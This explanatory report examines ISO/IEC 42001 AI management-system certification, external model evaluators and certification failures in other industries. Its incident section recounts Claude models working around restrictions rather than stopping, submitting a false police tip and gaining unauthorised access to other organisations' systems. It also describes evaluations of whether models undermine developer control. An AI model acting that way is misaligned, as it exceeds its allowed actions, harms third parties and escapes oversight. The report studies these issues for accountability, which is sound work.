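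DQS, a certification body, describes the same two-stage audit for ISO/IEC 42001, followed by periodic surveillance. The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year, as TrustAtlas' *ISO 42001*, an anonymous reference page, also notes. A surveillance audit is shorter than the first audit and need not cover the whole system, but the auditors must look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints and the company's response to earlier findings. Before the certificate expires, the certifier examines the whole system again and decides whether to renew it.

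If Anthropic's certificate dates from about the time of the announcement, it will need renewal around the start of 2028. Anthropic has released several generations of models since January 2025, and the certifier did not have to approve each one.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

An auditor with no knowledge of AI could read a laboratory's risk assessment and miss what it leaves out. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore sets minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Each must also complete at least 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems and, within the last five years, have either spent ten days auditing management systems or completed three such audits.

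The requirements for the leader of an audit team are higher. A leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, supervised by someone who has carried out at least three for ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could meet that condition when the standard came out, so ISO accepts three audits for ISO/IEC 27001 instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Until the end of 2027, someone whose audit experience is entirely in information security can lead the audit of an AI company.

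A year of AI work is a modest requirement for someone who may have to judge whether a leading laboratory has overlooked a risk. The standard compensates by letting a team pool its knowledge, which must cover risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, machine learning and all the controls in Annex A. Every member must also know the usual risks of the client's business sector. Psychology and mental health are not on any of the lists. How the certifier defines the sector and whom it sends will therefore probably determine whether the auditors of a companion chatbot know how emotional dependence develops.

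Other rules protect the auditors' independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, but it may lecture on public training courses if it gives only general information. It may not carry out its clients' internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It also may not outsource certification work to another organisation.

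ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how long an audit must last, followed by nine pages of worked examples. ISO sells the full text for 159 Swiss francs. A certificate does not have to state how many days the auditors spent, so a customer who wants to compare how thorough two audits were would have to ask both companies.

BSI, the British standards body and a certifier itself, writes that certifiers must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to be accredited for this work. The market is young. According to CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, the United Kingdom's accreditation service recognised its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, only in January 2026. Schellman, which works under American accreditation, had completed Anthropic's first audit a year earlier. That audit predated ISO/IEC 42006 and the qualifications above, but later audits for the same certificate should meet them.

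### What a certified company may claim

Certifiers usually give their clients a mark to display. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a client may not put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A helmet maker could therefore put the mark on its letterhead but not on a helmet. A badge beside a chatbot's window would have much the same effect on users as a mark on packaging.

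OpenAI displays its badge on a page about the company's security practices, where the risk of confusion is smaller. Announcements are often worded more loosely. The title *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) makes it sound as if the product itself had passed. *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025) correctly names the management system in its title, but then states that the certificate "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". ISO/IEC 42001 contains no requirements for an AI system's capabilities.

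Anthropic words its announcement more carefully, describing the certificate as one for "our AI management system". The announcement also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring", meant to verify that systems behave as intended, among the key elements of the company's framework. But a customer cannot learn from the certificate how the models scored. Companies can write sentences like these without misusing a mark, but the sentences still encourage readers to conclude that an outsider has approved the product, which is the conclusion the rule on marks is meant to prevent.

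### How to read a scope statement

A certificate's scope statement lists the products, activities and roles the auditors considered. Elmer reproduces ServiceNow's scope statement in a footnote. It limits the certificate to the management system "supporting ServiceNow AI", which consists of the company's AI agents and tools for business software, including those built on other companies' models. ServiceNow holds the certificate "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", according to version 1.0 of a statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

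The word "supporting" in the statement shows that the auditors assessed the management system behind the tools, rather than the tools themselves. The product description shows which products the certificate covers. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary for AI, a producer designs, develops and tests AI products, and a provider supplies them to others. Certification only as a user of AI does not cover how a company builds AI. Because ServiceNow's tools also run on other developers' models, the auditors could examine how ServiceNow selects and monitors those models, but not how those developers trained them.

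The version number of the statement of applicability identifies the list of controls that the auditors used. A buyer can ask for that version and see which of the 38 reference controls the company left out, and why. If the company has since issued version 2.0, the buyer can also ask what changed.

The four companies describe the coverage of their certificates very differently:

| Company | Products covered, as the company describes them | Certification body | Access to the certificate |
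|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed with the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | Schellman | Trust Center |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Not named on its security page | Not mentioned on its trust portal |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Mastermind | Service Trust Portal, with the audit report |
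| ServiceNow | ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools | Not named in its announcement | Scope statement printed in its announcement |

OpenAI's description is the broadest and matters most for ordinary users. According to the same page, its certificates for information security and privacy cover only the API and the versions of ChatGPT for large organisations and universities. The free version of ChatGPT is a consumer product, so it falls under the AI management system but outside the scope of the other two certificates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of products and audits updated on 28 July 2026, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so customers cannot use it to check which products the words "consumer and business" include.

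It is less clear whether the certificate covers Anthropic's consumer products. Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article about its commercial products and refers readers to a separate page for the free and paid consumer versions of Claude. This does not prove that the certificate excludes the consumer versions, because a company may simply organise its help pages by type of customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of security credentials, confirms the standard and a date of 21 October 2025 but does not name any products. The certificate's scope statement determines which products it covers.

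Microsoft has sought certification product by product. It first announced certification in March 2025, for the two versions of its assistant for office work. The certifier was Mastermind, a firm accredited by the International Accreditation Service. Microsoft later announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers rent AI models, and for Security Copilot. Oracle likewise has several AI management systems, including one for cloud services and one for health services. The statement that Microsoft is certified is therefore too vague to help someone choose a Microsoft product. Neither of Microsoft's announcements mentions the Copilot app for consumers.

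A broad scope is good for users because it leaves fewer products unexamined, but each product gets less attention unless the certifier adds enough audit days. Auditors could examine an office assistant more closely for a certificate that covers only that assistant than for one that covers everything a laboratory makes.

### Who asks for certificates

Nobody appears to have published a reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A total would be hard to interpret anyway, since a company may hold one certificate for everything or one for each product. The holders include many of the largest sellers of AI. CEPA names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM.

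CEPA attributes the demand to corporate customers being nervous about AI and having few official rules to rely on. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties under its AI Act until 2027 and 2028. In the United States, NIST's framework is voluntary and has no comparable certificate. An employee of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given the firm a structure for managing AI risks and data security while regulation lagged behind.

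Certificates are also convenient for buyers. A bank choosing among ten chatbot suppliers can ask them all for certificates in an afternoon, whereas testing ten chatbots would take its staff months. Demand can then pass down the supply chain, because ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on managing suppliers, which a certified company can partly satisfy by asking its own suppliers for certificates. Elmer says ServiceNow's certificate helps customers with their own compliance. Microsoft offers its certificate for the same purpose in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, but tells customers that they must still engage an assessor for their own controls and for their Copilot setup.

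CEPA calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". That describes fairly well how companies use it, but they ask mostly about the risks that concern them. A bank that buys an assistant for its staff will ask about leaked data and wrong answers, but has less reason to ask whether the supplier's consumer chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. Those people are unlikely to ask for the certificate's scope statement.

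### Evaluators who examine models and risk claims

Outside organisations other than certifiers also assess AI laboratories. In one report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

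METR asked whether a company's risk assessment was correct, and accepted its conclusion while rejecting much of its argument. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would not normally reach either finding, because the auditor compares the assessment with the company's own procedure and criteria. A certificate also cannot record a mixed verdict like METR's. The auditors may express such doubts in their report, but the public sees only that the company is certified.

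METR's review also had weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. Its announcement of 15 October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*, granted six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues published five days later but had worked under the older terms.

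Two METR publications of 5 November 2026 drew on much more private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers how the redactions affected them. Greater access allowed METR to make a better-informed judgement, but readers could check less of the evidence for it.

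OpenAI began a similar programme on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. "Embedded" means their staff work inside the company for a time. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models, during training, in tests and in internal use, try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.

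What the assessors may publish depends on their contracts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

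Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on requests for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

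These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that employees are the people who can tell an assessor what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

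One advantage certifiers have over evaluators is a settled procedure. Auditors routinely interview staff in stage 2, and a company that refused would be very unlikely to pass. The company cannot rewrite the auditors' findings, though it can appeal against a decision. But the audit report is confidential unless the company agrees to release it, as Microsoft has done for users of its portal. A certified company can lawfully withhold the whole report, which goes further than Anthropic's and OpenAI's ability to redact part of what an evaluator publishes.

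Management-system auditing and model evaluation overlap more than their methods suggest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses its models, which a management-system auditor could reasonably check too. The auditor would compare the monitoring with the company's plan, while an evaluator with enough access could also search for misbehaviour that the monitoring had missed.

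The evaluators concentrate on catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers. Neither METR's reviews nor Apollo's project covers emotional dependence or users in crisis. Transluce's project comes closest because it includes OpenAI's internal tests for manipulation. A certified management system has to consider effects on individuals in general, so its auditors have a wider scope in principle, even if they see less of the models.

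### What a certified company must do after an incident

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

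Whether ISO/IEC 42001 applies to such an incident depends first on the certificate's scope statement. These actions happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal work, before any customer was involved. A certificate for the development of Claude models would normally include testing, but one limited to the supply of commercial products might not.

If the incident falls within the scope and breaches a requirement, such as a company rule that test models must not act on real websites, the corrective action duties in clause 10 apply, including a search for similar cases. Suspending internet access deals with the immediate problem, but to fix the cause, Anthropic would have to find out why the model could get around the restrictions and why nobody noticed the false tip for two months. Anthropic would also need to reconsider its risk assessment if the fix significantly changed how it tests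 models.

An earlier investigation shows how much work it can take to search for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. It notified everyone affected.

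The October report does not contradict that result, because submitting a false tip is less serious than breaking into a computer system. An auditor could still ask why Anthropic defined the September search by severity, and whether a broader search would have found the Philadelphia tip sooner. The auditor could also ask who checked the first search for gaps, because the company found the missing transcripts while doing something else.

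ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier's audit team to be able to trace signs of incidents "with serious negative effects on affected persons" back to the responsible part of the management system. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier can carry out a special audit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend a certificate if the system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements. An incident alone does not require suspension. A company that detects an incident, reports it and corrects the cause may be using its management system as intended.

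The public evidence does not settle whether that happened here. Anthropic's disclosures show that it investigated, but not whether it did so because of ISO/IEC 42001, its own safety policies or outside pressure. The incidents also do not prove that the certificate was undeserved, since no auditor had promised that Claude would stay off police websites. The next surveillance report would be better evidence, because it should show whether the auditors examined the July tip and accepted the remedy, and what cause Anthropic gave for the delay. Anthropic could publish that report, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require it to.

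## Does certification track safety? Breast implants, a factory fire and injury records

To find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI products safer, researchers would have to compare the harm done by the products of certified and uncertified companies over several years. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The standard is young, and nobody systematically counts most of the harms that chatbots do. The evidence therefore has to come from older certification schemes for medical devices, clothing factories, workplace safety and industrial pollution, each of which only partly resembles AI certification.

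### The wrong gel in the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Under EU law it needed certificates from a *notified body*, a certifier designated by a member state to check products against EU rules. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and, from 2004, also examined the implants' design file. PIP therefore faced more scrutiny than a company seeking an ordinary management-system certificate. The design file named an approved medical gel from the American supplier NuSil.

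Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, write that PIP's managers decided around 2000 to save money by using a much cheaper industrial gel. French criminal investigators dated the start of its use to October 2002. PIP filled implants at random with either the approved gel or the industrial one, so a woman could not learn which she had without an operation. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by 2010, and early studies indicated that the implants ruptured and leaked more often than those of other brands.

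*Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), which the French health-products agency Afssaps helped to write, lists twelve certification and surveillance audits of PIP by TÜV Rheinland between July 1997 and January 2010. All ended in PIP's favour. Six took place after October 2002, and the last ended seven weeks before French inspectors found the wrong gel.

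PIP escaped detection partly because it knew when the auditors were coming. Before each inspection, the company's owner replaced the unapproved materials with approved ones, according to *The History of PIP implants and their regulation by TUV Rhineland*, evidence to the UK Parliament from Mercer, the chair of an expert advisory group. Testing the implants themselves would have bypassed the deception, but the auditors did not have them tested.

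Sources give conflicting accounts of PIP's paperwork. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its records and falsified invoices to show the expected amount of medical gel. If the forgery was complete, an auditor who read every invoice would have found no sign of the industrial gel. But *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, relies on a criminal investigation that found a discrepancy in PIP's records. PIP's purchases of NuSil gel collapsed from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. An auditor could have noticed this without laboratory tests by comparing gel purchases with implant production.

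The warnings that exposed PIP came from outside the audits. In July 2008 a surgeon in Marseille reported an implant that had ruptured after eight months. The surgeon sent more reports, emailed Afssaps in November 2008 about the quality of implants from two makers, and wrote again in October 2009, but got no answer until March 2010. In November 2009 an expert working with Afssaps forwarded photographs of containers of a raw material that did not come from NuSil. One container was labelled with PIP's name and town.

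Afssaps discovered the substitution when it inspected the factory in March 2010. It had given PIP five days' notice because its inspection unit did not yet suspect fraud. Advance notice had helped PIP deceive TÜV Rheinland, but this time an inspector had received a photograph of the containers the day before the visit. Auditors of an AI company would likewise benefit from reading complaints before they arrive, especially from people the company did not select.

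Until then, public inspectors had done little better than the private certifier. Afssaps visited PIP in 2001, saw only NuSil gel and did not return for almost nine years. During that time it had five to nine full-time staff to inspect medical device makers.

The rupture data also misled the agency. By the end of 2009, health professionals had reported ruptures in about 0.11% of PIP's silicone implants, in line with other brands. Adding PIP's own reports raised the figure to 0.61%, but Afssaps attributed the difference to PIP reporting more diligently than its competitors. Once the scandal broke, doctors reported many ruptures they had not mentioned before, and by January 2012 the rate based on professionals' reports was about ten times as high as in 2009. A chatbot developer that counts complaints also faces underreporting, since a user who has come to believe a delusion has no reason to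 complain about the chatbot that encouraged it.

### What the courts expected of the certifier

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so its victims looked for someone else to sue. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

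The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*, held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, though the directive allowed it to do so and left it some discretion. But if evidence indicated that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" to find out whether the certificate could remain in force. The court reasoned that the duty to withdraw unjustified certificates would have no effect if notified bodies could ignore such evidence.

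The court also held that notified bodies' role in the procedure is to protect the people who use the devices, whereas a German appeal court had held that certification served only to get products onto the market. But the directive did not settle whether patients could claim compensation from a careless certifier, and the court left that to national law. Four months later the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported.

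French courts were stricter. The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV Rheinland liable, holding that surprise checks would necessarily have revealed the hidden gel. In the appeal that followed, the dispute was about what counts as evidence. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had known of nothing suspicious. It said that to spot the missing gel, its auditors would have had to pick out one material among many, work out how much of it each year's implants required and allow for existing stocks, which made sense only if they already had a reason for suspicion.

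The Cour de cassation disagreed, because the auditors had acknowledged checking PIP's purchasing department. The mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly in records they could already see, and it justified an unannounced visit. The German case had proceeded on the finding that TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records. This difference may partly explain why the two countries reached different results, which would mean that a certifier was more exposed to liability if it checked the records carelessly than if it didn't check them.

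A second French ruling of the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerns how the auditors behaved. They had recorded large and recurring deviations in sterilisation, incident reporting and the handling of complaints. Yet the French subsidiary that supplied the auditors played down these deviations and recommended keeping the certificate, while growing steadily closer to PIP. The audit procedure found the faults but failed when the auditors had to grade them and act on them.

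Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* presents the 2023 rulings as final confirmation of TÜV Rheinland's liability, but TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the court quashed all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the case to Lyon. The first ruling upheld the finding of negligence but annulled part of the judgment because the appeal judges had contradicted themselves about dates. They had blamed the certifier for everything since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and, by their own account, should have come to light in November 2004. TÜV Rheinland adds that criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its role was to verify procedures, "not to test the final products".

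That defence describes management-system auditing accurately, and it would apply even more strongly to ISO/IEC 42001, which does not require the certifier to examine a design file. *Schmitt* interprets a directive on medical devices and does not bind the certifiers of AI management systems, who work under private contracts. (Notified bodies will also have a role under the EU's AI Act.) Still, the court's reasoning is a useful guide to good auditing. Suppose a chatbot developer's plan calls for 500 test conversations before every release, but its computing bills show that it ran almost none in a year with ten releases. An auditor who had both documents should ask about the discrepancy, even though no rule requires auditors to reconcile the two.

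The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which replaced the directive, tightened the rules by requiring notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years. In the UK government's *Review into PIP implant scandal published*, health minister Lord Howe called the case deliberate fraud and said that "regulation alone cannot prevent" it. Most AI companies are not committing fraud, and honest mistakes are easier to find because nobody hides them.

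### A certified factory in Karachi

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, Pakistan, mostly for the German discount chain KiK. On 11 September 2012, a fire in its factory killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received certification to SA8000, a labour standard from Social Accountability International, an American nonprofit. The standard covers child labour, forced labour, wages, working hours, and health and safety.

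RINA, an Italian certification firm, issued the certificate after a local company inspected the factory on its behalf. *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012), published in The New York Times, described how barred windows and locked exits had trapped workers. A visitor could see these hazards, unlike the gel inside an implant, and SA8000 requires a safe workplace, not just a procedure for managing safety. Either the inspectors overlooked the hazards or the factory looked different on the day they came, since an employer can unlock doors for the length of an audit at no cost.

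RINA denied responsibility for the deaths. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of arson, which complicates the case because a certifier can hardly foresee such a crime. But fire precautions are meant to get people out whatever started the fire. In 2018 Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, reconstructed the fire digitally for lawyers supporting the survivors and concluded that simple measures such as open exits and working alarms would have saved lives.

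The ban on outsourcing in ISO/IEC 42006 addresses one weakness in this case, but the standard can do little about companies that temporarily change conditions for an audit. A chatbot company could assign extra staff to review worrying conversations during the week of an audit and move them elsewhere the week after. Auditors can guard against this by asking for staffing records from past dates that they choose, because it is harder for a company to make its past staffing look better than to add staff for an audit.

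The fire and the implants show that factories and products can be gravely dangerous despite certification, but not how often this happens. People remember Ali Enterprises because it burned, and certified factories without accidents rarely get coverage. To learn whether certified companies are safer on average, researchers have to count harm at many companies, including those without certificates.

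### Injuries at certified workplaces

Workplace injuries suit this kind of research because American employers have to record them. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 replaced in 2018, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it set requirements for processes but no limit on harms such as injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined whether certification to this standard is related to actual safety. Some of the world's largest certification companies supplied confidential lists of the workplaces they had certified, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics supplied injury records for individual workplaces. The study therefore did not depend on what certified companies chose to publish about themselves. The working-paper version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*,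 also describes these data.

Comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would not have been enough to show whether certification reduces injuries, because their injury rates may already have differed. One warehouse might have 4 injuries a year and another 10. If the first is certified and still has 4 the next year, it is much safer than the second, but certification has not reduced its injuries. If instead the second is certified and drops from 10 to 8 while similar warehouses stay at 10, certification has probably helped, even though it is still the more dangerous of the two.

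Viswanathan and colleagues separated these effects by timing. They used injuries before certification to test whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek it, then compared how injuries changed over time at certified workplaces and at similar uncertified ones. Certification attracted workplaces that were already safer, and it also reduced recorded injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Either effect makes the certificate useful to a buyer who wants a safe supplier, but only the second should matter to a government that wants to prevent injuries, because requiring every workplace to be certified would remove the first.

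Certificates were not assigned at random, so no choice of comparison group can fully rule out other causes of lower injury rates. A company may seek certification when it hires a better safety manager, who could reduce injuries with or without a certificate.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability improved after certification, in their case at 211 manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Their event study compared each firm's results around the time of certification with the results otherwise expected. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations and closely interdependent steps, where a mistake in one place spreads quickly. That is encouraging for AI companies, whose products often consist of a model, filters, instructions and outside tools that affect each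 other's behaviour. Among three certified companies in Iran, however, only one had a better injury record after certification than before.

This is the best evidence that a standard for processes can improve outcomes, and OHSAS 18001 is closer in form to ISO/IEC 42001 than the rules for implants are. But the conditions were favourable, because an injured worker is on the employer's premises, colleagues notice, the law requires a record, and the employer bears part of the cost through insurance and lost work. A person who grows dependent on a chatbot does so at home, and the company may earn more from that person than from a contented user who logs off sooner. It is therefore harder to assume that the company will fix the problems it finds.

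### Who pays the auditor

In all these schemes, the audited company typically chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when this changes. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit yearly environmental audits by private firms, which measured, among other things, how much soot and dust came out of the chimneys.

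The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at some of these plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

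Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more accurately when the rules rewarded accuracy, so incompetence cannot explain the earlier results.

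The plants' emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, a modest average effect that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers chose at random which plants came under the reform, they could attribute the fall to it with much more confidence than any comparison of certified and uncertified firms allows. But the reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central fund.

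Certifiers of AI management systems also depend on their clients for income, but they have more to lose than the Gujarat auditors, since a scandal could cost them their accreditation and reputation. The rate of false pollution readings in Gujarat is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate of false AI certificates. But TÜV Rheinland also had a reputation to lose and was under official oversight, and its auditors still played down what they found at PIP.

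Parts of the Gujarat reform would suit AI well. A group of large customers, or a regulator, could pay into a fund and assign certifiers from a list. Measurements would be easier to repeat for a chatbot than for a chimney, because someone else could run the same 500 conversations on the public version in an afternoon. But in Gujarat, a second auditor could repeat a reading and compare it with a legal limit. Two ISO/IEC 42001 auditors who disagree about a company's procedures may just have different opinions. The reform would work best for the test results in the management system, and only if the company or the law had stated what result was good enough.

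### An audit of an invented robot fleet

Even an honest auditor can give two companies the same finding when one has only a monitoring procedure and a few signed forms, while the other studies its monitoring data each week and changes the product as a result. *CEDAR-42001*, published in June 2026, tries to measure this difference.

Its method has two stages. The first breaks clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions, and fixed rules turn the assessor's answers into findings such as conformity, minor nonconformity or major nonconformity. The second keeps those findings and scores the evidence behind each one from 0 to 4 on five scales:

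- traceability, or whether records link decisions to responsible people
- operationalisation, or whether staff follow the practice consistently
- monitoring
- improvement
- integration across the layers of the system, from sensors to human supervisors

A requirement counts as "high assurance" if its scores for monitoring, improvement and integration average at least 2.5. A practice that scores 3 for traceability, 3 for operationalisation, 2 for monitoring, 2 for improvement and 1 for integration may well conform, but it doesn't count as high assurance because its last three scores average 1.67.

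*CEDAR-42001* applies the method to Meridian Robotics, an invented operator of autonomous mobile robots, for which the researchers wrote a full set of policies and records. They gave Meridian good emergency stops but weaker control of its AI. For example, Meridian did not monitor how its models performed in use, and it excluded the network that carries stop commands from the scope of its management system. Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) conformed, but only 49 of those (34.3%) reached high assurance. Monitoring and integration had the lowest average scores.

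The second percentage depends heavily on where one draws the line:

| Rule for high assurance | Conforming rows that reach it |
|---|---|
| Average of the last three scores at least 2.5 (main rule) | 34.3% |
| Same average, at least 2.25 | 44.1% |
| Same average, at least 2.75 | 22.4% |
| Same average at least 2.5, and none of the three below 2 | 30.1% |
| Average of all five scores at least 2.5 | 46.2% |

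Most conforming rows fall short under every rule, but this doesn't show how common such gaps are in real companies, because the researchers invented the company, wrote its flaws into the records, and chose the scales and thresholds. One analyst drew up the questions, and nobody has tested whether two assessors would give the same scores. A low score means that the records contain little evidence of, say, improvement, but doesn't prove that a control fails.

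Meridian could not yet have been certified either, because seven of its findings were major nonconformities that it would have had to correct first. The 89.9% therefore describes a company that would have failed its audit, and it is not evidence that certified companies are only a third safe.

Applying the same method to a real accident creates the opposite problem. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the American company Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then pulled over with the person still underneath. From public documents, the researchers could answer only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. Investigators write about what went wrong and seldom list the procedures that worked, so the score is weak evidence about Cruise's management as a whole. To test whether high-assurance companies cause less harm than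 companies that merely conform, researchers would need the full audit records of real companies, which are confidential.

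## EN 18286: the quality-management standard written for the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide which AI risks it will accept. The European standard EN 18286 also describes a management system, but one with a fixed purpose, which is to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, requires companies to be open about some others, and sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to run a quality management system.

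The essay-marking company would need one if it sold to schools in the EU, because the Act counts AI that evaluates what pupils have learned as high-risk.

### Why the EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

EU product laws usually set goals and leave the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, seven months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. The two bodies can adopt international standards in full, so they could have avoided much of the drafting by adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

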